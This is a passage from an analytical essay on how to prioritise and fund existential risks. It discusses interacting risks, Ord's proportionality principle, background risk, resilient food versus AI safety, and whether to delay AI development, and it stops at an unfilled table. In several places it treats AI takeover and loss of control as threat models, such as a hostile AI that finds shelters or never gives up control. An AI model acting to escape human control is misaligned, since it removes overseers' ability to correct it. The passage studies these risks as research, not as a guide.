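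Studying two risks together can also reveal that evidence for one is evidence against the other. James Miller, in a paper in *Foresight*'s special issue, *Existential risk to humanity*, argues that this is true of unfriendly AI and the "great filter", whatever stops life from spreading through space. One possible reason is that an AI system that destroyed its makers might spread from star to star, where astronomers could notice it. If something has ended nearly every civilisation without leaving a trace, it is unlikely to be an AI system of this kind.

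The third premise is therefore partly true. Even if single-risk studies included all the important interactions, someone would still have to check that the studies of climate change and nuclear war had not both counted the same catastrophe.

### Cremer and Kemp's critique

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that the field overlooks interactions because of how it defines and studies risk. Beard and Hobson (2024) included a version of this argument in *An Anthology of Global Risk*. Cremer and Kemp criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism, a strong form of longtermism, and total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, however many people share it.

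Cremer and Kemp argue that these values enter the analysis through the definition of existential risk, which refers to humanity's "potential". They would separate the study of what could cause extinction or global catastrophe from the ethical debate about which futures are good. This separation would help joint analysis, because adding the risk from weapons to the risk from AI makes sense only if both figures refer to the same kind of outcome.

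Cremer and Kemp also reject the usual division between direct risks and risk factors. They would ask how much climate change raises the overall likelihood of extinction, given the present state of the world, and by what plausible routes. Researchers tend to ask instead whether climate change could kill everyone, conclude that it probably could not, and give it a lower priority. In their view, searching for "the one hazard to kill them all" favours speculative dangers such as AI, because a complete story is easier to tell when there is little data to contradict it.

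They recommend assessing how a hazard combines with weaknesses in society and with people's responses. For example, a chapter on volcanoes in Beard and Hobson's anthology compares the locations of active volcanoes with those of important factories and transport routes, and finds that even a fairly small eruption in the wrong place could do worldwide harm. Researchers who consider only the most explosive eruptions would miss this danger.

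Responses to a threat can also be dangerous. Cremer and Kemp point out that the threat of sudden nuclear war was used to justify giving the American president alone the power to launch a nuclear attack. They also cite a study that found more people died in natural disasters where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size of the disaster. The powers may not have caused the extra deaths, because badly run governments might be both quicker to use them and worse at rescuing people.

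In the comments on *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer's post about the paper, one reader complained that the paper took on too much at once and often asserted claims without arguing for them. The reader's main example was its treatment of differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp say it is unclear why this would work better than banning the dangerous ones. The reader replied that they had ignored the case for it. Part of that case is that a country can gain an advantage by breaking a ban, whereas few countries need much persuasion to develop a better vaccine.

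Cremer and Kemp have a precedent for bans. A 1976 convention prohibits the hostile use of weather modification and seems to have curtailed further research. But armies may find it easier to give up a weapon of doubtful value than a technology as useful as AI.

They also want a much wider public to help decide which risks are worth taking, because the field is concentrated in a few elite universities and depends heavily on very rich donors. The same reader objected that they say nothing about how a democratic process could include future generations. This is a real difficulty, but a small group of experts cannot consult future generations either.

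The dispute about values may matter less in practice than Cremer and Kemp suggest. Someone who rejects transhumanism and wants billions of ordinary people to go on living on Earth for thousands of years also has good reason to prevent engineered pandemics and the loss of control over AI. Their criticism of the field's methods is harder to dismiss, but it creates a problem for their own proposal. If a single probability for AI is too speculative to trust, a model that needs a probability for every effect of AI on war, food and politics will be even more speculative. Cremer and Kemp accept that complex assessments are more difficult but expect them to be more accurate, which is true only if researchers know enough about the links they add.

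### Kuhlemann on slow risks

In *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit*, Kuhlemann (2018) offers a psychological explanation for what the field neglects. Kuhlemann calls many of the risks that people regard as existential "sexy" and other global catastrophic risks "unsexy". As Nathaniel Cooke explains in *a gentle introduction to risk frameworks beyond forecasting*, sexy risks centre on technology and are neat to study, while unsexy ones develop gradually out of people's behaviour and are hard to study or explain.

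In the 2019 talk *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks*, Kuhlemann argues that unsexy risks may be far more urgent but get fewer resources because they are complex, build up unnoticed and trigger people's cognitive biases. A fishing village would notice at once if the fish disappeared overnight, but it may hardly notice that each year's catch is slightly smaller than the last.

One reason to analyse the three sources together is that a ranking by direct risk will put slow damage near the bottom, regardless of its effect on other dangers. Kuhlemann's main example is overpopulation, which the 2018 paper calls the most unsexy and pervasive global catastrophic risk of all. On this view, population growth is a pattern that produces many risks rather than a single hazard.

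One reply is that climate change, the best-known slow risk, now gets plenty of attention. Jehn and colleagues find that existential and catastrophic risk researchers publish most about AI and almost as much about climate change. Soil erosion and biodiversity loss are better examples of neglect, since neither has its own cluster in that literature.

Overpopulation is also a doubtful choice for the top of the list. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that people have worried for half a century that population growth might cause civilisation to collapse, but that research increasingly suggests the population will peak and begin to decline this century. This makes it less likely that population pressure will keep growing without limit, though the peak could still be harmful, particularly if each person consumes more.

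People may also ignore a risk because it is small, so neglect is not evidence that a risk is large. Kuhlemann explains how a serious slow risk could escape notice, but someone still has to estimate how much harm each slow risk does, including by making other dangers worse.

### The cost of joint analysis

The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of risks. Three classes can affect one another in six ways, counting each direction separately. The twelve risks on Pamlin and Armstrong's list can do so in 12 × 11 = 132 ways. If each of the twelve either happens or does not, there are 2^12 = 4,096 possible combinations. Researchers have good data for very few of them. A model could fill the gaps with guesses and produce a precise total, but if that total were wrong, nobody could tell which guess had caused the error.

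Fisher raises a deeper doubt, arguing that complex networks can switch suddenly into a different state, sometimes with no identifiable cause. He gives the example of a pile of sand that grows one grain at a time. The next grain may start a small trickle or bring down the whole pile, and there seems to be no way to know which beforehand. Banks had often failed with only local damage before Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy in 2008 set off a worldwide crisis. One mathematical warning sign had risen before the bankruptcy, but people recognised it only afterwards. If global risks behave like this, a joint model may be least able to predict the interactions that matter most.

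Joint analysis also takes time away from specialist work. In 2020, the number of new papers rose in the pandemic cluster and fell or stayed the same in every other cluster. Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers had moved from other risks to COVID-19. If researchers moved to studying interactions in the same way, that could leave fewer people to answer the questions that any joint model depends on. For example, estimating how nuclear war would combine with climate change requires knowing how much soot burning cities produce.

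These are good reasons not to attempt a single model of everything, but useful joint work can be much simpler. In another chapter of Beard and Hobson's anthology, Richards, Lupton and Allwood use an extensive literature review to draw a diagram of how climate change could lead to food shortages and the collapse of societies. Such a diagram can help people see where one failure would contribute to another, even if nobody knows how likely each step is.

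Remedies can be compared in a similar way. Fisher cites a 2017 proposal by Baum and Barrett to put all global catastrophic risks into one analysis, partly to examine the trade-offs between them. Even a simple table could help, with a row for each remedy, a column for each risk, and a plus or minus sign in each cell.

Bostrom suggests that worldwide surveillance and preventive policing might be the only way to stop individuals from using some future technology to destroy civilisation. A specialist in biological weapons might record only the benefit, since the police could catch someone building a deadly virus. Cremer and Kemp see a danger that an authoritarian government would take over the system, which could help it stay in power permanently. The table would have a plus under weapons and a minus under tyranny, and researchers could fill it in without estimating probabilities.

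An analyst cannot tell from the signs alone whether the surveillance is worth having, because that depends on the size of both effects. But the signs are a reason to look for a remedy with fewer drawbacks, such as screening DNA orders, which would not require monitoring everyone. Specialists could help without giving up their own research. For each proposed remedy, an analyst could ask a virologist, a climate scientist, an arms-control expert and an AI researcher whether it would reduce or increase the danger they study, and use numerical modelling only where their answers conflict.

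## Dividing effort among interacting risks

To split a budget among risks, a government or charity needs to compare how much good an extra dollar would do if spent on each risk, which a table of plus and minus signs doesn't show. Most rules for making this comparison treat each risk separately, so they need some adjustment when the risks interact.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The best-known rule comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time. It breaks the good that an extra dollar does into three factors:

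good per extra dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness

Importance is the good that solving the whole problem would do. For an existential risk, Ord usually measures it by how much the risk contributes to total risk. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar increases those resources, so it is high when few people are working on the problem.

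Suppose a risk contributes 2 percentage points to total risk, the world spends $50 million a year on it, and each 1% increase in spending removes 0.1% of the risk. Another $1 million would increase spending by 2% and remove 0.2% of the risk, or 0.004 percentage points. If the world already spent $5 billion a year, the same $1 million would remove only 0.00004 points.

This example assumes constant tractability, meaning that each doubling of the budget achieves about as much as the last. This assumption is plausible for research, because researchers tend to try the most promising ideas first. It is wrong for a vaccine factory, which saves nobody until it is finished. It can also be wrong for a very new field, where the first donor may find nobody to hire.

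### Ord's principle of proportionality

In *The Precipice*, Ord starts by asking how the whole world should ideally divide its resources among the risks. He says a single donor should give wherever this brings the world's actual spending closer to that ideal. If all the risks are equally tractable, or if nobody knows which are more tractable, Ord recommends giving each risk a share in proportion to its contribution to total risk. He calls this the principle of proportionality.

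Ord credits the idea to Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had proposed it as a conjecture. It follows from the three factors if tractability is the same for every risk and doesn't change with spending. An extra dollar then does good in proportion to the size of the risk divided by the money already spent on it. For example, if the world spends $100 million on a 10% risk and $20 million on a 2% risk, an extra dollar does equal good on either, so moving money from one to the other would gain nothing.

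The weak point in Ord's approach is tractability, which he treats as essential for setting priorities but makes little effort to estimate. Some risks seem to differ greatly in tractability even at first glance. Biologists understand how a pandemic spreads, and many of the remaining obstacles to stopping one are problems of engineering or regulation. Researchers still disagree about how an AI catastrophe would unfold and how much time there is to prevent it, so they know less about which safety work would help.

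Even a moderate difference in tractability can change how money should be divided. Ord estimates the existential risk at 10% from AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, so dividing money between the two strictly in proportion to risk would give AI three quarters. If work on pandemics were three times as tractable as work on AI, the ideal split would be equal.

The result also depends on whether a risk's contribution includes its effect on other risks. Based on Ord's figures, dividing a budget among the three classes by direct risk alone gives environmental degradation about 1.5%. Adding his highest guess for climate change as a risk factor raises that share to about 8%. These shares are rough because some of the extra risk is already counted in the figures for AI and weapons.

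### Soon, sudden and sharp

Ord also argues that, among risks that otherwise look similar, people should give priority to those that are soon, sudden or sharp. There is less time to deal with a risk that is soon, and later generations can work on later dangers. A sudden catastrophe, one that unfolds in days, leaves little chance to respond once it has begun. A risk is sharp if smaller disasters of the same kind are unlikely to come first. Ordinary epidemics give governments some practice for a terrible pandemic, but there may be no comparable warning before people lose control of a superhuman AI system.

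Ord doesn't say how much weight each test should have. Someone could use his tests to argue for putting AI first, because it has the highest probability and may be sharp, or for putting nuclear war first, because it could happen tomorrow and would leave humanity more vulnerable to everything else. Without agreed weights, people can easily choose the tests that support what they already believed, and so can a company or government with something to gain.

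One way to limit this is to treat the tests as clues to the three factors. A sharp risk is likely to remain neglected for longer, because no small disaster will frighten governments into spending money on it. If a risk is soon, less money from other people will arrive in time. If it is sudden, responding after it starts is less tractable, so more of the budget should go to prevention or advance preparation. This still takes judgement, but it stops people from counting the same advantage twice, for example by giving a risk credit for being sharp and again for being neglected.

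### Targeted and broad interventions

A targeted intervention, such as a telescope that searches for asteroids, addresses a particular risk. A broad intervention, such as keeping the peace between great powers or improving how governments make decisions, reduces many risks at once. The main argument for broad interventions is that risks interact. If great-power war adds about 1.7 percentage points to total risk, as Ord guesses, preventing it is worth far more than his figure for nuclear war alone would suggest.

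Broad problems are usually less neglected, though. Governments had reasons to want peace long before anyone studied existential risk. If the world spent a hundred times as much on keeping the great powers at peace as on preventing engineered pandemics, and both efforts were equally tractable, an extra dollar for pandemics would do about 200 times as much good. This is because Ord estimates that the pandemic risk is twice as large, and the spending on it would be a hundred times smaller. The spending ratio is invented, but the example shows that a broad intervention can be very important and still be a poor use of the next dollar.

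This argument leaves out dangers that nobody has foreseen. Ord puts the risk from them at 1 in 30 over the next century. No targeted programme can address them, but competent governments and good relations between states might. Some people who distrust all such estimates compare them to the calculations that left banks exposed to huge losses in 2008. They would spend first on resilience, meaning water, food, medicine and shelter for survivors, and the energy and preserved knowledge they would need to rebuild. Resilience is a sensible precaution against a catastrophe whose survivors face no further attack. It would do much less against a hostile AI system that could find the shelters, so someone who accepts Ord's ranking can't rely on it against AI, the largest risk.

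### Do people spread money too evenly?

Total risk depends on the product of the chances of surviving each danger. Counterintuitively, a small increase in the chance of surviving the worse danger can therefore reduce total risk more than a large increase for a lesser one. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives an example with two independent catastrophes. Humanity has a 4% chance of surviving the first and a 40% chance of surviving the second, so its chance of surviving both is 1.6%. Raising the first chance from 4% to 9% increases the overall chance to 0.09 × 0.40, or 3.6%. Raising the second from 40% to 80% increases it to only 0.04 × 0.80, or 3.2%.

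To find the best way to divide a budget, Elga and colleagues assume that each dollar spent on a given risk raises the chance of surviving it by the same amount. If *s* is the present chance of surviving a risk and *a* is the increase per dollar, risks with a lower ratio *s*/*a* should get more money. A risk should therefore get more if money does more to reduce it, or if humanity is less likely to survive it.

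They then tested whether people divide money this way. In the first experiment, 783 Americans imagined that they ran an organisation devoted to reducing existential risk. Each made six decisions about how to divide a hypothetical $100 million among three risks, after reading how likely each disaster was and how much the money could reduce it. Two further versions presented the same problems differently, bringing the total to 2,072 participants.

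Participants gave more to the risks that money could reduce a lot, as they should have. But they gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive, and they spread the money too evenly. Elga and colleagues measured the spread by entropy, which is 0 if all the money goes to one risk and about 1.10 if each of the three gets a third. The best answers had an average entropy of 0.83, and the participants' answers 1.03. Some of this gap could come from averaging if the score used the mean answer to each problem, because if two people each give all the money to a different risk, their mean answer splits it between the two.

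Rewording the problems hardly changed participants' answers. One version described each risk by the chance of avoiding it, and another also gave the factor by which the full budget would multiply that chance. In the version that gave this factor, 59% of participants failed an attention check, compared with about a third in the others. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete budgets instead, each labelled with how much it would reduce total risk.

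It is less clear that real funders make this mistake. The participants were members of the public, and in some of the problems humanity had almost no chance of survival. In one example that Elga posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the three disasters had probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which left less than a 0.1% chance of surviving them all. A reader replied that the real risks are much smaller, so one can simply add up the reductions in risk. Elga agreed that the effect is modest when the chance of surviving each risk is above 90%. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small improvement to the first is worth 10% more than the same improvement to the second. If the chance of surviving the first is 80%, it is worth about 24% more.

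Dividing a budget too evenly does little harm in such cases. Suppose a fund could add half a percentage point to either the 90% chance of surviving the first risk or the 99% chance of surviving the second. Spending everything on the first risk raises the overall chance of survival by 0.495 points, and an even split raises it by about 0.473. The loss is much larger if money does more good against one risk than the other. If the fund could still add half a point to the 90% but only 0.05 points to the 99%, an even split would achieve only slightly more than half the gain from spending everything on the first risk.

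An even split also looks better when returns diminish. Participants in the experiment were told that the last dollar would do as much as the first, in which case spending everything on one risk is often best. Proportional allocation is based on the assumption that each further dollar does less, so every risk should get something. Elga and colleagues accept that diminishing returns are more realistic. Spreading money around may therefore be a mistake in their experiment but a reasonable rule of thumb for a large foundation.

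### Background risk

Reducing one risk is worth less when the background risk is high. Thorstad uses a 2017 model by Millett and Snyder-Beattie to show how large this effect can be. In the model, the world spends $250 billion to lower the risk of biological catastrophe by 1% of its present level. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that, without such a catastrophe, humanity would number 10 billion for a million years. Using one of their three estimates of the biological risk, they calculate that the programme would cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved.

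That figure ignores other catastrophes that could end those million years early. Let *b* be the biological risk per century and *r* the total existential risk per century, with both staying constant unless the programme changes them. The expected number of life-years that the programme adds is:

10¹² × 0.01*b* ÷ [*r* × (*r* − 0.01*b*)]

The 10¹² is the number of life-years in a century with 10 billion people. Because *r* appears twice in the divisor, multiplying the total risk by 20 cuts the programme's value to about 1/400. Thorstad also calculates what happens if the programme lowers the risk only in this century, which is more realistic because people today have little control over distant centuries.

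| Cost of saving one life-year | Total risk of 20% per century | Total risk of 1% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Biological risk falls in every century | $7,100 to $20,000 | $18 to $50 |
| Biological risk falls in this century only | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

For comparison, Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. On these figures, the programme is better value only if the total risk is low and the benefit lasts. The more dangerous the future is, the less humanity gains from removing one danger, so people who want more money for preventing existential risk weaken their case when they stress, as they often do, how dangerous the future is.

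Thorstad allows an exception if humanity is in a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Getting through this century would then secure a very long future. Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall this way, and anyone who relies on the exception needs to explain why later centuries would be so much safer.

Background risk matters more for the size of the budget than for how to divide it. If one programme lowers the risk from weapons by 0.1 percentage points this century and another lowers the risk from AI by the same amount, the value of both depends on the same later dangers, so a high background risk reduces their value equally.

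The ranking can change if the benefits last for different lengths of time. In Thorstad's model, a permanent reduction is worth about 100 times as much as a reduction for one century when the total risk is 1%, but only 5 times as much when it is 20%. Someone who thinks the total risk is high therefore has less reason to prefer a lasting treaty to a vaccine that will be obsolete in fifty years. The model also assumes that the programme leaves every other risk unchanged, so it undervalues measures that also reduce background risk, such as improving relations between nuclear powers.

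### Remedies that serve several risks

The three factors describe problems, but people spend money on remedies, and one remedy, such as screening DNA orders, can reduce several risks. The following table uses invented numbers to show how many percentage points each remedy would take off each risk, assuming all the remedies cost the same.

| Remedy | Reduction in weapons risk | Reduction in AI risk | Total |
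|---|---|---|---|
| More vaccine factories | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Better tests of AI systems | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Screening of DNA orders | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

A biosecurity fund would choose the factories and an AI fund would choose the tests, so neither would choose the screening, which reduces total risk the most. Separate funds could also pass over other shared needs that Avin and colleagues identify, such as making critical digital systems withstand both errors and attacks, or keeping society running when people have to avoid contact with one another.

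A remedy's benefits can be added up only if the risks don't overlap. If the 0.03 points counted under AI were the same catastrophes as half of the 0.06 points counted under weapons, the screening would be worth only 0.06 points in total and would drop to last place.

Funders can also go wrong by treating their uncertainties about different risks as independent. When a forum writer named Jonas made this assumption in a method for ranking risks, a reader objected that the chance of recovery after civilisation collapses affects many of them. Jonas replied that the assumption will often hold, since uncertainty about AI probably has little to do with uncertainty about pandemics. Both could be right, because evidence that survivors would rebuild quickly should lower estimates of the existential risk from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, but would hardly change the estimate for an AI system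 that never gives up control. Research on recovery could therefore shift a budget more than equally good research on nuclear war, pandemics or climate change alone.

### Resilient food compared with AI safety

Resilient foods, earlier called alternative foods, are foods that people could produce with little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed, sugar made from wood or straw, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. The world stores roughly half a year's supply of food. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that, without aid or migration, about 90% of those who survived the initial disaster would starve if the sun were blocked for five years.

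They compare spending on research and planning for these foods with spending on AI safety. They built two models with the same structure. One takes several inputs from a survey of researchers, and the other uses Anders Sandberg's estimates. Each input is a range, and they use a computer to draw thousands of combinations from the ranges and count how often spending on food is the better use of money.

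| Average assumption or result | Model with survey | Sandberg's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of research and planning | $80 million | $40 million |
| Years the preparation stays useful | 20 | About 75 |
| Yearly chance of full nuclear war between the United States and Russia | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Loss of humanity's long-term potential from such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the preparation would prevent | 30% | 20% |
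| Value of the next dollar for food, compared with AI safety | 400 times | 100 times |
| Value of the 100-millionth dollar for food, compared with AI safety | 6 times | 4 times |

In both models, the AI safety field eventually has about 500 researchers, each costing $6 million over a career, for a total of $3 billion. Doubling their work would prevent another 3% of the bad outcomes. The existential risk from AI in the models is a little over 5% on average. The probability that the 100-millionth dollar does more good spent on food than on AI safety is 84% in the first model and 93% in the second.

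Neglectedness explains much of this result. People had spent less than $1 million directly on preparing these foods for a catastrophe, so the first useful steps, such as making sure that national leaders know the foods exist, were still cheap. The ratios apply to the next dollar spent, not to the whole budget. In a companion study, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues say that AI safety is the more important cause and should get more money in total.

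The survey is weak evidence. Only 8 of the 32 researchers who received it replied. Two of the eight were authors of the paper, and four were affiliated with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which ran the survey and works on resilient food. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the result in favour of food. Sandberg's estimates don't rely on the survey and still favour food, but he is also one of the paper's authors.

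The estimated harm from nuclear war matters more. Denkenberger and colleagues report that their conclusion reversed only when they set three to five of the most important inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges at once. But Sandberg's range for the loss from a nuclear war is only 5% to 10%. A yearly chance of 0.5% adds up to about 39% over a century, so an average loss of 7% implies a risk of almost 3% per century. Ord's figure for nuclear war is 0.1%, which at the same chance of war implies a loss of about 0.3%. Using that loss would make spending on food almost thirty times less valuable, enough by itself to rank the 100-millionth dollar spent on food below spending on AI safety.

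If Ord's 10% for AI also replaced the models' 5%, the advantage of resilient food over AI safety would shrink about fiftyfold. The next dollar for food would still do roughly twice as much good as a dollar for AI safety, but the 100-millionth would do less than a tenth as much good as a dollar for AI safety. This comparison is rough because Denkenberger and colleagues count partial losses of potential that Ord would not call existential. The case for some spending on resilient food is therefore much stronger than the case for the full $100 million, at least for someone who shares Ord's view of nuclear war.

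Interactions between risks can shift the result in either direction. Resilient food would also help after crop diseases, extreme weather on several continents or a regional nuclear war. In the survey-based model, shortfalls of about 10% in the world's harvest account for roughly as much of the benefit as full nuclear war, because they are more likely. In Sandberg's estimates, these shortfalls hardly matter, because he expects them to do almost no permanent damage. Denkenberger and colleagues also suggest that a catastrophe could leave people with worse values, which advanced AI might then make permanent. If so, preventing a famine could improve the outcome from AI.

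On the other hand, advanced AI could shorten the time for which the food research is useful, either by destroying humanity or by providing better technology for surviving a famine. If it arrived in ten years, the preparation in Sandberg's model would be useful for only 13% of the time he assumed. Someone who expects advanced AI soon should therefore value resilient food less, even if the chance of nuclear war stays the same.

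A food plan could make war more dangerous. Mikhail Gorbachev said that studies of nuclear winter were one reason he reduced the Soviet arsenal, so governments that believed the world could still eat might keep more weapons. Denkenberger and colleagues call this moral hazard and estimate that it cancels 4% of the benefit in one model and 0.4% in the other. They base this partly on how little arsenals shrank after scientists warned of nuclear winter. That is a single case, and other factors also affected arsenals, including the Soviet Union's lack of money. The true effect could therefore be larger, though it would have to be many times larger to outweigh the benefit.

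The foods also have to be produced in time and keep people healthy. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers an even worse disaster, in which farming stops altogether. It finds that factories might be able to replace farms before stored food ran out, but that this is "by no means guaranteed". Production would be more likely to scale up in time if companies were already making these foods for ordinary customers. Some of the foods still need to be more nutritious, and their long-term health effects are uncertain.

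A government could also fund AI safety or resilient food to save lives in the present generation, which avoids Thorstad's objection because it doesn't require accepting longtermism. The estimated costs per life saved vary widely. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate $16 to $12,000 for AI safety, assuming an AI catastrophe would kill 9 billion people. They cite $0.20 to $400 for resilient food in a 10% harvest shortfall, and $900 to $7,000 for global health charities.

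### Where funders stand

Funding for AI safety has grown greatly since the studies that called it neglected. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites an estimate that people spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, and billions on making AI more capable. A single philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. According to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving spent $168 million on technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. Its biosecurity grants grew from $30 million to $65 million over the same period, and had already passed $150 million partway through 2026.

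If importance and tractability had stayed the same, a twentyfold increase in spending since 2020 would mean that an extra dollar now does about a twentieth as much good. Coefficient Giving has reasons to think both have risen. Its staff believe that AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years, which is the kind of consideration Ord's "soon" test covers. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) adds that better AI systems have made useful safety experiments easier. Neither point is enough to tell how large the increases are, and people who work on a cause may be too quick to see such improvements.

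In 2024 and 2025, Coefficient Giving spent between five and six times as much on AI as on biosecurity, while Ord estimates that the risk from AI is three times the risk from pandemics. This doesn't necessarily conflict with proportionality, which applies to the whole world's spending. Governments already pay for disease surveillance and vaccines, so a private funder may need to spend more heavily on AI to bring the world's spending closer to proportional.

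Until recently, Coefficient Giving tried to make the last dollar spent on each cause do equal good, moving money to any cause where it would do more. The three factors rest on the same reasoning. The 2025 letter says that the organisation now needs to pay less attention to such trade-offs, because nearly every budget is growing and many of its best grants went to groups that its staff helped to start. A comparison of available grants would have missed these groups.

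Staff time now limits Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity work more than money does. This complicates the usual measure of neglectedness, because a field can have plenty of money and still lack people who know how to spend it. In that case, a donor might do more good by funding training for researchers or grantmakers than by adding to the money available for grants.

Smaller donors can leave some of these decisions to a pooled fund. Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* describes a fund whose grantmakers look for gaps in the funding of global catastrophic risks and can respond to urgent opportunities within days. If the grantmakers can see what other funders are doing, this approach follows Ord's advice to move the world's total spending toward the ideal split instead of dividing every budget that way.

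Funders have started to take some interactions into account. Coefficient Giving invited biosecurity proposals in 2026 partly because, it said, AI could make it easier to develop new biological weapons. A fund with separate budgets for AI and biosecurity could still undervalue such work if each team counted only the reduction in its own risk, as in the example of DNA screening.

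## Delaying AI while other risks continue

Funding for AI safety does little good if researchers run out of time to use it. Governments and companies could give them more time by developing AI more slowly, but people would meanwhile still live with nuclear arsenals, a warming climate and increasingly accessible biotechnology. If a safe and very capable AI system could have reduced those dangers, delay would prolong people's exposure to them. The best pace for AI development therefore depends partly on the environmental and weapons risks.

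### State risk and transition risk

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of risk. A state risk accumulates for as long as a dangerous condition lasts. A world with thousands of warheads on alert faces some risk of nuclear war every year, so two years are about twice as dangerous as one. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from passing through a change once. Switching on the first superintelligent system would be just as dangerous after fifty years of development as after ten, unless people used the extra time to make it safer.

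McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, uses the distinction between state risks and transition risks to ask whether superintelligence should come sooner or later. The case for it arriving sooner is that an aligned system could reduce many state risks at once, for example by inventing defences against asteroids or helping people settle other planets. The case for it arriving later is that every extra year gives researchers more time to lower the transition risk from AI.

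The first argument assumes that whoever controls the system would use it this way. A government with an obedient superintelligence might prefer winning wars to preventing them, and AI would then remove less of the other risk than assumed.

Baum compares launching a superhuman AI system to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people would refuse, but someone who is broke and would soon die without expensive treatment might agree. Similarly, if an AI system had a 50% chance of killing everyone, but humanity had a 60% chance of dying out without it, launching it might seem safer. Baum infers that reducing emissions and poverty could lower the risk from AI, because people in less desperate circumstances have less reason to gamble.

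This choice between launching and abstaining leaves out the option of waiting. If the 60% risk from other dangers were spread over a century, they would have about a 9% chance of ending humanity in the first ten years. If safety research lowered the AI risk from 50% to 40% in that time, launching after ten years would give humanity a 55% chance of survival, compared with 50% for launching at once.

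### When delay lowers total risk

Let *p* be the risk from launching AI today, *d* the amount by which a year of safety work would lower it, and *h* the risk during that year from other dangers that safe AI would have removed. Launching today gives a survival chance of 1 − *p*, and waiting a year gives (1 − *h*) × (1 − *p* + *d*). When *h* is small, waiting is better if:

*d* > *h* × (1 − *p*)

Delaying AI lowers total risk only if AI risk falls each year by more than the yearly risk that AI would have removed. The second quantity includes the factor 1 − *p* because AI can remove other risks only if its own launch goes well. McAleese leaves this factor out, and would speed AI up if each year without it added more than about 1% to the other risks. With his starting figure of 50% for AI risk, the break-even point is closer to 2%, so his version is slightly too favourable to speeding AI up.

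That 50% is a guess at the probability that a superintelligent system launched in 2022 would have caused an existential catastrophe. It lies between Ord's 10%, which allows for a serious effort to make AI safe, and the 90% or more that McAleese thinks possible with no safety work. He also guesses that researchers would need about 50 years to bring the risk close to zero, so each year of delay would lower it by 1 percentage point.

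McAleese compares this gain with Ord's estimates for the other dangers, spread evenly over the century. Natural hazards add 0.0001% a year, nuclear war adds 0.001%, and all the state risks together add about 0.003%, or about 1/300 of the gain. He concludes that, if these were the only other dangers, humanity could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much risk. But at that rate, the risk over a thousand years comes to about 3%, nearly as much as Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics this century. On McAleese's own assumptions, the last 950 of those years would also add almost no safety.

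### How fast safety research lowers the risk

The whole comparison depends on the 1-point fall. McAleese describes it as an estimate of both one year's progress and the total time needed, but these are the same guess. He correctly argues that uneven progress would still have the same average rate, but whether to wait one more year depends on how much the risk would fall in that year. If researchers solved the easy problems first and removed 40 of the 50 points in twenty years, the risk would fall by only a third of a point in each of the next thirty years.

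Safety progress could also speed up as the launch approaches, since researchers will know better which kind of system they have to make safe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) points out that nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of safety research removes. Gan models a leading AI company during the 18 months it might take to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task. The inputs come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress.

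In the model, the chance that people permanently lose control of AI is 75% if the company develops AI at full speed. The chance falls to 8% if the company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops AI up to a year late. The company can return to its original pace because its computing power keeps growing. If that power quadruples in a year, an eighth of it can do the research that would have taken half of it a year earlier, leaving the rest for safety and customers.

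That is a fall of 67 points for a year's delay, compared with McAleese's 1 point. The gap shows how little anyone knows about *d*, though neither figure is a measurement and the two papers describe different periods.

Delay could even make AI more dangerous. McAleese worries that hardware would keep getting cheaper, so more groups could build a superintelligent system, including poorly funded groups without safety teams. If this outweighed the progress in safety, *d* would be negative and delay would be harmful regardless of the other risks.

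### Where the answer flips

Superintelligence might also protect people from other new technologies. McAleese adds up Ord's estimates of the existential risk from engineered pandemics, unforeseen human-made dangers and other technologies, and gets a total of about 8% this century. He concludes that speeding up AI might lower total risk if these dangers are greater than the risk from AI or are growing, and that delaying AI would lower total risk if they are relatively small or shrinking.

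Whether delaying AI lowers total risk depends mainly on how fast the AI risk falls, even though the 8% risk from other dangers is close to Ord's 10% for AI. Spread evenly over a century, 8% is only about 0.08% a year, less than a tenth of the assumed gain from delay. However, many of these other dangers are also transition risks, and they may not be spread evenly. If a technology that let small groups build deadly viruses arrived in the 2030s, delaying AI past then would mean facing it without a superintelligent system's help.

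The table shows how much AI risk would have to fall in a year to justify a year's delay, assuming that safe AI would remove all the other risk.

| Other dangers | Other risk per year | Fall needed if AI risk is 50% | Fall needed if AI risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
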